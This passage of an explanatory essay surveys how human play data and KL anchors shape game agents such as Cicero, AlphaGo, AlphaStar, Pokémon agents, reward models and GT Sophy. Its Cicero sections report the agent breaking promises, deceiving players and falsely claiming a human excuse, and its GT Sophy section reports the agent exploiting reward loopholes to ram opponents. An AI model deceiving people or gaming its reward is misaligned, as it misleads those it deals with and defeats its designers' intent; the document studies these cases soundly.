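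*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how often each agent's most probable order for a unit matched the human player's. DORA's matched 29.1% of the time, and even the protected human-started agent's matched only 37.8%. The paper also mentions an earlier attempt to improve an imitation agent by reinforcement learning, which had led to a breakdown in cooperation.

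A likely reason is that the starting networks directly shape only the early games. After that, the agents learn by playing copies of themselves, and nothing in the reward refers to people. If the agents stop responding to offers of unneeded support, making those offers no longer affects the score, so random changes during training can erase the habit and nothing restores it. All the copies change together, so none is at a disadvantage. But an agent without the habit might lose potential allies in a game with people.

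### What an anchor preserves

Jacob and colleagues preserve the human influence by penalizing the policy's KL divergence from an anchor policy, τ, with weight λ. The formula for the resulting policy follows from a short calculation.

Suppose that the other players' behaviour is fixed and that the agent's policy, π, is already the best one under this penalty. Now move a tiny amount of probability, ε, from action b to action a. If u is the value of an action, the expected reward changes by ε[u(a) − u(b)]. The penalty changes by

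ελ[log(π(a)/τ(a)) − log(π(b)/τ(b))].

If the reward rose by more than the penalty, the move would improve the policy. If it rose by less, moving probability the other way would improve it. At the best policy, the two changes must therefore be equal. Setting them equal, dividing by ελ and taking exponentials gives

π(a)/π(b) = [τ(a)/τ(b)] · exp([u(a) − u(b)]/λ).

This holds for every pair of actions, so each action's probability is proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ). The odds of choosing one action over another are the human odds multiplied by a factor that grows with the difference in their values.

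In the earlier example, people went right only 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9, and going right earns one point more. With λ at 1, the one-point difference multiplies those odds by 2.72, which raises the probability of going right to 23%. With λ at 0.5, the multiplier is 7.39 and the probability is 45%. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability is 99.96%.

When two actions are equally valuable, the exponential equals 1 for any λ above zero, so the agent keeps the human preference between them exactly. Lowering λ makes an agent quicker to abandon habits that lose points, but it doesn't change habits that don't affect its score. The anchor stops mattering only when λ is exactly zero, because any split between equally good actions is then optimal.

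Anchoring an agent to human games helps it follow conventions, which are often better than the alternatives only because people already use them. But anchoring can preserve prejudices in the same way. If recorded players tended to attack Austria when attacking Italy would have worked just as well, an anchored agent would do the same, putting whoever was playing Austria at a disadvantage.

Exact ties are rare in practice, so the choice usually depends on how large the difference in value is compared with λ. Suppose one opening is better than another by 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of the final score. This difference multiplies the human odds of choosing the better opening by only 1.1 when λ is 0.01, but by about 22,000 when λ is 0.0001.

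The other players' behaviour is not fixed in a real game, so the program repeats the calculation many times for every player. Each time, it rates a player's actions by how well they would have done against the other players' choices in earlier rounds.

Jacob and colleagues tested agents that used the anchor only when planning their moves, without further training. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as a pure imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than agents that searched without an anchor. Staying moderately close to human play therefore made the agent stronger. The StarCraft agent AlphaStar had used a similar penalty in training, partly to help it explore.

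### Diplodocus among people

The next step was to keep the anchor throughout self-play, which Bakhtin and colleagues did in 2022 with Diplodocus, an agent that combined human-anchored planning with reinforcement learning. Diplodocus models players as differing in how closely they follow human habits. When it predicts their moves, it draws a λ for each player from between 0.0001 and 0.1. It chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so it treats others as more bound by habit than itself. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, which keeps its openings varied and closer to those people play.

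The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid the people by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with different ranges of λ. A third, BRBot, had learned to do as well as possible against an imitation of human play, and the fourth was DORA.

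| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The averages have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. DORA's low score is harder to attribute to chance. DORA had beaten top players in the two-player variant, but it was about average among people of mixed ability in this test.

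The tournament did not include an agent that started from human play and trained without an anchor, but the researchers tested such agents against a varied pool of other programs. The two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%, the human-started agent with frozen proposals 20%, the one without frozen proposals 15%, and DORA 13%. All five used the same network architecture, so the anchor probably explains much of the difference. They also found that agents without an anchor moved away from human play during training, whereas Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well.

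Three expert players also reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while another called it very weak. The expert who praised Diplodocus-Low thought Diplodocus-High would be unpleasant to play against because it seemed "very much in it for itself". The third expert would have found Diplodocus-High frustrating as a neighbour because it kept pursuing its preferred alliance after the other player had declined.

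The two versions scored within a percentage point of each other, so their developers could not have learned about these differences from the results. If the experts were right, the range of λ chosen for training affects what an agent is like as an ally or a neighbour. But each expert saw only a few games, and the disagreements suggest these impressions are not very reliable.

The experts agreed more about DORA. One said it did not seem to account for vindictiveness, and another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. This might be expected from self-play, since a player trained to maximise its score has no reason to hold a grudge. DORA therefore had little opportunity to learn that people hold grudges.

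### Cicero's account of its own plans

Conversation raises questions about honesty that do not arise in the same way when agents only move pieces. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that Meta built for the full game. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

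Cicero combines a planning program anchored to human play with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. A language model trained only to imitate those messages would not reliably reflect the agent's plans, so Meta's researchers made Cicero's model write each message to match a set of intended moves.

To train it, the researchers had to work out which moves each human message implied. The orders players eventually gave were an unreliable guide, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. They therefore trained a second model, using only turns that seemed truthful, to infer the moves from the conversation. To choose those turns, they estimated how likely the other player was to complain next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and left out the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

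The second model then labelled the messages in the training data with the moves they implied. If a player had falsely promised support, the label would ideally be the promised support and not the attack that followed. The language model learned from these pairs how people talk about a given plan. During games, the planning program gave the language model the moves that Cicero intended to make that turn.

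This ties what Cicero writes about its current orders to what it plans at that moment, but it doesn't make promises binding. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it carries out the latest version. In choosing an action, it maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

which picks out the most probable action under the anchored formula. Here τ imitates what people do after a conversation like the one Cicero has had, and λ is 0.003. Suppose people who have made a certain promise keep it 99% of the time and break it 1% of the time. The anchor then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 99, or about 0.014. Cicero would break the promise if it expected to gain more than 1.4 percentage points of the final score by doing so.

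The planning program also chooses only the current turn's moves. A model that imitates people fills in the moves for later turns, and small talk isn't based on any plan. Telling a neighbour about an intended attack would be honest but would put Cicero at a disadvantage, so the researchers filtered out messages that revealed too much about its plans. Cicero could therefore mislead a player by leaving out its plans, even if everything it said was true.

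### Broken promises

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute Meta's descriptions of Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" and as an agent that would "never intentionally backstab". They give examples from Cicero's games that they consider incompatible with both descriptions.

In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the agreement with Germany before it offered England help, so a later change of plan cannot explain the offer. In another case, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression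 agreement with Russia, and when the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

In the strangest example, which had nothing to do with strategy, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The design suggests how such messages could get through. A promise to help if somebody invades is conditional, so it doesn't have to match any order in the current plan. The language model had learned to make such promises from people, who do not always mean them, and it probably learned the excuse about the phone call the same way. The messages it imitated still included lies, because the researchers had removed the most suspicious turns only from the second model's data.

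The disagreement is partly about what honesty requires. Meta's method is meant to produce messages that are true when Cicero sends them. Park and colleagues also expect an honest agent to keep its commitments. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. An agent can deceive under this definition without having beliefs or intentions, so it does not matter whether Cicero meant to mislead England. But Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league, so a handful of examples cannot show how often it misled people.

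*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 new games between Cicero and people, of which Cicero won 20. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero played the other countries. Participants recorded their planned moves before negotiating, and marked their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies. A program translated the messages into a structured form so the researchers could compare what players said with what they did.

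| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that recipients took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. Knowing in advance that they would be playing against an AI may have made them more suspicious. They also lied to it more, marking 273 of their 5,151 messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of 2,276 messages to each other (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

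The low rate of broken commitments does not refute Park and colleagues. Only about half of the cases the program identified were real, and it missed others. It compared specific moves with specific orders, so it could not detect betrayals of a general agreement to work together. It would probably also have missed a conditional promise like the one to England.

The evidence that Cicero wins mainly through strategy is stronger. People changed their plans at Cicero's suggestion only half as often as at another person's, but it still won nearly every game. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, only some of which could communicate. The most effective form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which was too little to distinguish from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Those games had no human players, so they don't measure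 how much conversation helps against people, but they suggest that Cicero's success did not depend much on deception.

### Lying in a game that allows it

Diplomacy does not force an agent to lie at any particular rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive their opponents without saying anything untrue. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12 human games in which the players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages, or about 5%, as lies. Developers could reasonably build an agent that lied more than Cicero, or one that never broke a promise. None of these studies tested how many points an agent would lose by always keeping its promises.

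Players who lose by a broken promise, though, knew before the game started that agreements were not binding, and they were free to betray the others too. When only the result of the game is at stake, Cicero's willingness to break promises is closer to a style than to a value-laden bias, like bluffing in poker. A prize or an entry fee would make the broken promises matter more, as money does when poker agents seek out weak players.

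Players accept that others may deceive them about the game, but they haven't obviously accepted deception about whether they are talking to a person, as in Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta's researchers did not tell the league's players that Cicero was in their games. The researchers expected people to treat a known agent differently, and players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. They told everyone afterwards and asked for consent to publish the conversations. It was reasonable to want a fair test, but players couldn't make an informed choice about talking to a machine. A language model trained on people's messages will tend to write as though it were a person, and that tendency is value-laden even in a game where lying about troop movements isn't.

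Bakhtin and colleagues noticed that Cicero overused "he", "him" and "his" when writing to other players, another habit that came from human data and not from the rules of Diplomacy. Of the pronouns they searched for in the training data, 75% were masculine and 1% were feminine. The choice of pronoun does not affect who wins, so optimizing only for the score creates no pressure to correct the habit. But it can misrepresent the people in the game, and different training conversations or a simple correction would have changed it. It therefore fits the definition of a value-laden bias better than most of Cicero's broken promises do.

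Cicero's negotiating method would also raise more serious questions outside a game. Cicero requests whichever move has the highest expected value for itself among those the other player is likely to accept. This is competent play in Diplomacy, but in a negotiation over a salary or a loan, an agent with the same rule would systematically favour whoever deployed it, and the other party might not know how it chose its proposals. The researchers mention fraud as a possible misuse of the technology.

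The same estimates of value can also protect the person receiving an offer. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) use Cicero's value function to examine proposals between human players. They calculate what the recipient would gain if the sender kept the promise, what the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and what the sender would gain from the recipient's cooperation. A classifier combined these three numbers with the text of the message, and about 95% of the messages it identified as lies were lies. A developer could use such a tool to warn players that an offer looks too good to be true and leave the decision to them.

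## StarCraft II and Go: what remains of human data after reinforcement learning

In Diplomacy, an agent that started from human games drifted away from human play unless it was penalized for doing so, and the drift hurt its results because it needed allies who understood it. Go and StarCraft II are usually played one against one, so an agent can give up every human habit without confusing an ally, and any habit that remains must have another cause. DeepMind built strong programs for both games and measured what human data contributed.

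### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and the much stronger Lee Sedol five months later, began as an imitator. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could pick the human player's move 57% of the time in new positions. They then copied the network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning against its own earlier versions. The two kinds of training change the network's settings, θ, in almost the same way:

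imitation: Δθ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂θ

reinforcement learning: Δθ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂θ.

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s. In imitation, a is a person's move, and training makes it more likely. In reinforcement learning, a is the network's own move, and z is 1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Human moves do not appear in the reinforcement learning formula, so people influence the result only through the network's initial weights.

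The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the imitator, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the imitator, rather than the improved copy, to suggest moves. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A network that strongly favours one move gives the search few alternatives to examine. AlphaGo therefore kept the imitator for suggesting moves, but its network for judging positions learned from games the improved copy played against itself.

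DeepMind dropped human games from its training data for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started the program from random settings and trained it only by self-play with search, the method AlphaZero later used for chess. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to imitate amateur games, and tested both kinds of network on professional games.

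| Network | Chose the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught program was the stronger player after less than a day of training. It matched the professionals' moves less often than the imitator did, but the gap was only three to five percentage points. It had never seen a human game and still chose the professional's move about half the time, so much of professional play seems to follow from the rules. Some of the remaining gap may come from human mistakes that AlphaGo Zero does not make, and some from choices between equally good moves, but the match rate can't separate the two.

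Silver and colleagues also tracked joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go. During its three days of training, AlphaGo Zero found five that are common in professional play, but the sequences it played most often kept changing. After 10 hours, the most frequent was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also use, and AlphaGo Zero later replaced this with a previously unknown variation. Self-play can therefore lead an agent to find a human pattern independently and later drop it. This was a single run, however. AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez differed between runs, and another run of AlphaGo Zero might have kept the known 3-3 sequence.

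The larger AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote, in a post quoted by Scientific American, that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Master differed in other ways. It used the same network design and learning method, but also relied on hand-written descriptions of the board and quick simulated games, either of which could have held it back. The result does show that a Go program doesn't need human games to become extremely strong. To find out whether human games do lasting harm, the researchers would have had to start AlphaGo Zero from human games and change nothing else.

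### How AlphaStar used human replays

StarCraft II gave the opposite result. In this video game, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and see only what their own units see. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions per game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) used human data at several stages of AlphaStar's training.

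AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, and was then fine-tuned on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Each replay also supplied a summary, z, of the player's strategy. (This is not the z in the AlphaGo formula, which stands for the game result.) The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything the player used during the game. The network learned to predict actions both with and without this summary. With imitation alone, AlphaStar was better than 84% of ranked human players.

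AlphaStar then learned by playing other agents, and its reward was the result of each game. Throughout this stage, a KL penalty discouraged it from departing from the imitator. In some games it also received a summary of the strategy in a human replay and earned extra reward for following it. In others it was free to choose its own strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues kept the human influence mainly to help AlphaStar explore. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning then makes it build aircraft less often, before it can discover what they are good for. Suppose an air attack requires 20 steps in the right order. An agent that picks the right step one time in ten would complete the sequence about once in 10²⁰ games, while one trained to imitate humans that picks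 it nine times in ten would complete it in about 12% of games (0.9²⁰), often enough to learn from the results.

The researchers added the uses of human data one at a time to measure the value of each. The table gives ratings on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's very easy bot 418 and its "elite" bot 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
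| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategy summaries | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the very easy bot. Starting from the imitator helped a great deal, but further training added only 84 points to the imitator's score. Adding the penalty, which anchored the agent to human play, raised the score by another 380. As in Diplomacy, starting from human play helped more when an anchor preserved it. In StarCraft II, though, the anchor helped by keeping useful strategies available to the agent, which had no partner who needed to recognise them.

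Human data made a very large difference in these experiments. However, they used one map, one match-up and less training than the full system, so they do not prove that StarCraft II is impossible to learn from scratch.

### What the human influence preserved

AlphaStar did more than repeat human games at a higher speed. The mix of units it built changed during its 44 days of training, and the final version played without being given a summary of a human strategy. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, far ahead of the version trained only to imitate human players.

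Some human habits survived. AlphaStar could select groups of its units anywhere more flexibly than people can, and could target places outside its camera view more precisely. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior", meaning the replays' influence. Human players had never made such moves, so the imitator gave them little probability, and the penalty for departing from the imitator discouraged the agent from trying them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on watching the agent play. Training the same agent without the penalty and counting how often it used the extra abilities would test the explanation directly.

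Human play also returned through AlphaStar's opponents. Self-play can go round in circles, with an agent learning to beat its latest copy while forgetting how to beat older ones. The researchers therefore trained a league of agents and regularly saved copies of them as opponents. The main agents spent half their games on saved opponents, choosing each with a probability proportional to a function such as

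(1 − x)ᵏ,

where x is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent. If k is 2, an opponent that it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time.

Other agents in the league, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. After succeeding or running out of time, an exploiter could restart from the imitator's settings, which kept bringing human strategies back into the league. In the simplified tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

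Tseng and colleagues suggest trying something similar to this league against KataGo's blind spots. Its effectiveness for AlphaStar is hard to judge because the agent played online under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. AlphaStar's researchers acknowledge that those games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agent over repeated play.

### A fair contest with a machine

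A computer can win a real-time game by being faster than its opponent without being better at strategy. Earlier StarCraft programs could perform tens of thousands of actions per minute or watch the whole map at once. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these abilities make some strategies useless and make comparisons with people difficult.

AlphaStar's first matches were open to a similar objection. In December 2018, a preliminary version beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, in all ten of their games. It was not restricted to a camera view, and it had looser limits on its actions than the later agent, so a losing player could reasonably complain that it saw and did more at once than a person can. When DeepMind tried an early version with a camera, Komincz won the game.

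DeepMind responded by setting new conditions, which *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the final agent, describes as "professionally approved". The agent had to move a camera around the map, could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and reacted with a delay of about 0.11 seconds. It still made slightly more effective actions per minute than its human opponents on average (183 to 211, depending on which of the game's three factions it played, compared with 165 to 205), but its fastest bursts were much slower than theirs.

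With the camera limit, the imitator's win rate against the elite bot fell from 96% to 87%. The limit on actions does not appear to have weakened the agent. In the simplified tests, its rating was 1,540 under the limit, 1,411 when it could act twice as often and 1,392 without any limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning a range of strategies.

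Wünsch wrote that the final version felt "very fair", but he was a member of the team and an author of the paper, so his judgment is not independent. The researchers note that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches. By contrast, the developers of OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, did not require it to use a camera.

The reward for winning doesn't determine how much a machine should be allowed to see or do. Competent designers disagreed about this, and their decisions affected human opponents, so an agent's reliance on superhuman speed can count as a value-laden bias. The stakes were low in AlphaStar's case. It played only people who had opted in to the experiment, a choice Cicero's opponents did not have, although these players did not know which of their opponents was AlphaStar.

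### Pokémon agents that learn from recorded battles

Developers still train agents on replays before improving them by reinforcement learning, as they did with AlphaStar seven years ago. Competitive Pokémon suits this method because players battle on a website, Pokémon Showdown, that records their games. Each player commands a team of creatures and chooses every turn whether to attack or switch creatures, without knowing the opponent's choice.

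Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, collected more than 475,000 battles. The records show only what a spectator would see, so the researchers had to reconstruct each player's view and infer details of the teams from usage statistics. They then trained networks on the recorded moves, giving better moves more weight. If τ(a) is the share of people who choose action a in some situation, one version of the method maximises

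Σ τ(a) · w(a) · log π(a), with w(a) = exp(βA(a)).

The advantage, A(a), is the estimated value of an action minus the average value of the actions the agent would take. The constant β sets how strongly training favours better actions. For fixed weights, the best policy makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) · w(a). The average cancels out because it is the same for every action in a given situation. This leaves the same formula as for the anchored Diplomacy agents, with β in place of 1/λ.

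The method therefore preserves human habits as an anchor does, but without a separate penalty. A move that nobody makes gets no weight, however good it is, unless the network generalises from other situations. In practice, the method only approximates the formula, because the researchers cap the weights and the estimated values contain errors. They also tested a version with an added term that rewards any action with a high estimated value, even if people did not take it.

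The largest agent trained on human battles had an estimated 41–58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the edition of the game. Grigsby and colleagues then added battles between their own agents, which raised the range to 64–80% and put the best agents in the top 10% of active players. The agent now imitates a mixture of human and machine play, described by τ. But the researchers deliberately made the added battles unrealistic, so the network can use cues such as an unusual opening creature to distinguish them from normal human games. It can then learn from the extra battles and still predict human behaviour in human games.

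Much of the human influence on a newer program lies outside its network. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes this agent, which plays battles with two creatures per side. It first learned by imitating replays, then trained by self-play with search. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people online. The network alone loses even to a simple search program, so most of the agent's strength comes from search.

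During self-play, Yu's agent used several hundred teams that people had designed, and it estimates an opponent's hidden statistics from records of human teams. A turn can offer hundreds of combined actions, so the agent searches only a shortlist that its network rates as likely. If the network inherited a low rating for a good action, the search might never discover that the action is good. Yu reduces this risk by reserving places on the opponent's shortlist for switches and a once-per-battle special move, and by letting the agent's own shortlist cover every action at the start of the search.

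To find out which human habits an agent has kept, researchers could compare its choices with human choices before and after reinforcement learning, as the AlphaGo Zero team did with professional players' moves. Win rates don't measure this. Researchers would learn most from situations where several actions are about equally good.

### Value leanings inherited from pretraining

Language models start from a far larger body of human data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and developers then train it further for particular purposes. One purpose is to serve as a reward model, which scores the answers of other models during their reinforcement learning. Its objective is narrow. People compare pairs of answers, and training commonly reduces

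−log [1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))],

where r is the reward model's score and A is the answer that people preferred. The loss falls as A's score rises above B's. Comparisons between other answers provide little direct guidance on how to rank two answers that nobody compared, so the model's earlier tendencies may decide.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found such tendencies in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word or word fragment that a model could produce. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

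The difference persisted across 54 versions of the question. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, which psychologists call agency, relatively higher, while models based on Gemma favored words about relationships, or communion. Both groups still had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma group averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama group averaged 3.67 and 2.33. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as one would expect if the scores reflect a view of what is good.

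The researchers found the same leanings in the original Gemma and Llama models before any reward training. They also calculated what reward would turn one language model into the other. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, a model that starts with probabilities π₁ and ends with π₂ behaves as if its reward had been

r(a) = λ · log[π₂(a) / π₁(a)] + constant.

This ratio can be huge for a word that neither model would use, so Christian and colleagues also weighted each word by its average probability in the two models. They compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models this way. In every pair, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the difference generally grew with model size.

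Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 comparisons, the gap became much smaller, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

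The most striking gap appeared in reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, and this term may also have preserved the leaning, much as AlphaStar's penalty preserved human ways of playing. No one has yet trained the same models without the term, so the gap does not show that the leaning would persist regardless of the amount of data.

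These leanings fit the definition of a value-laden bias better than a favourite opening in Go does. Developers can reasonably choose either base model for the same task, and people disagree about whether freedom matters more than love. A language model trained on these scores could give users answers that lean one way without anyone having chosen the direction. But most of the evidence comes from one-word answers, so the size of the effect in ordinary conversations is less certain.

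### When reinforcement learning leaves a habit alone

An inherited habit is safest when it costs no reward, but even a costly one can last if training rarely tries the alternative. Suppose a network gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is a number that training can adjust, and earns 1 point for being right. Its expected reward is p, which changes with x at a rate of

p(1 − p).

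The rate is 0.25 when p is 50% but 0.0099 when p is 1%, so basic reinforcement learning starts out about 25 times more slowly when p is 1%. If p is zero, the network never gives the right answer and learns nothing.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how initial training on unbalanced data affects later learning. They first trained networks to classify images, such as handwritten digits, with the i-th most common class appearing at a frequency proportional to i^(−β). With ten classes and β at 1.2, the most common class makes up about 41% of the examples and the rarest less than 3%. They then trained the networks with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

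The more uneven the first stage was, the longer the networks took to learn the rare classes, and the fewer of their parameters changed. Training only on the rare classes helped at first, but the networks later began to forget the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues also studied language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These models stayed close to their starting point, and their internal representations changed little.

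Their study examined which problems a model learns to solve and did not measure its values. But if reinforcement learning changes a language model so little, a leaning that doesn't affect the reward will probably remain after training. For instance, training a model to solve more mathematics problems probably wouldn't change how it ranks freedom and love.

AlphaGo Zero's training did much more to break habits than AlphaStar's did. Before each search in self-play, the program mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, giving the noise a one-quarter weight, so that it might try any legal move. The search then explored the promising moves further, and the results of millions of games showed whether those moves won. A corner sequence that lost games could not last long. AlphaStar's training could not rely on random trials in the same way, because a single unusual move in StarCraft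 II is rarely useful without hundreds of others to support it.

A developer who wants to remove an inherited leaning therefore can't count on more training for an unrelated reward. They have to make the leaning affect the reward or add examples that favour the alternative, and they must avoid an anchor that restores it. The developer can test whether this worked by repeating the whole procedure from a different starting model, as Christian and colleagues did with Gemma and Llama. Game researchers could do the same with replays from two communities that play differently. If the trained agents still differ in the same way as the players they copied, they have kept the inherited habit.

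## Gran Turismo: writing sportsmanship into a reward

AlphaStar's designers made its matches fairer by limiting what the agent could see and do. Such limits can't enforce some norms of motor racing, because any driver can ram a rival, and whether a bump is an offence depends on the circumstances. Sony AI had to express those norms as numbers in the reward for its racing agent, GT Sophy.

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained the agent GT Sophy from scratch in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game made by Polyphony Digital. GT Sophy adjusts its steering and its acceleration or braking ten times a second. Within a day or two of training, it was lapping faster than 95% of the human players in the researchers' data, but it took much longer to learn to race near other drivers.

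### The terms of the reward

At each decision, GT Sophy's reward is a weighted sum of several terms. The developers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

| Term | Value before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, or zero while off it |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby car, negative if the agent loses ground |
| Leaving the track | Minus time off the track × speed² |
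| Hitting a wall | Minus time in contact × speed² |
| Tyre slip | Minus a measure of how much the tyres slide sideways |
| Any collision | −1 |
| Rear-end collision | Minus the squared difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | −1 |

The last term applies only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, a very fast track. It covers hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, and colliding in a curve unless the other car ran into the agent from behind.

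Several reward terms mainly help the agent itself. When Wurman and colleagues removed the penalty for leaving the track, lap times on another circuit rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%. They added the passing term because an agent rewarded only for progress would follow a fast car instead of risking a collision to overtake it. The passing term also subtracts points for losing ground, so an agent can't gain reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car.

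But the passing term gives the agent the same reward whether it outdrives a rival or knocks the rival into a spin, and only the collision terms distinguish the two.

### Who is to blame for a collision?

The game signals when two cars touch but not whose fault it was. In organised races, human judges called stewards decide who was at fault, and their rules are ambiguous. Stewards consider what happened to the cars after the contact, and they tolerate some accidental contact. Even a careful driver may be unable to avoid bumping the car ahead if it brakes a fraction of a second earlier than expected.

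Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the developers tried to deal with this. They first penalised every collision, whoever caused it, so the agent became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. As a demonstration, the developers made the penalty very large, and the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove on alone.

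The developers then tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes, and the agent learned to hit opponents in ways the rules didn't penalise. Just over a week before its first public races, GT Sophy raced against some of Polyphony's best drivers. It pushed cars out of the way and blocked so aggressively that the testers said stewards would disqualify it.

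In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches by giving every collision a small penalty and adding larger ones for rear-end and unsporting collisions. Wurman, who led the project, later said on the Gran Turismo website that "we all underestimated how hard it would be" to get sportsmanship right.

### The price of contact

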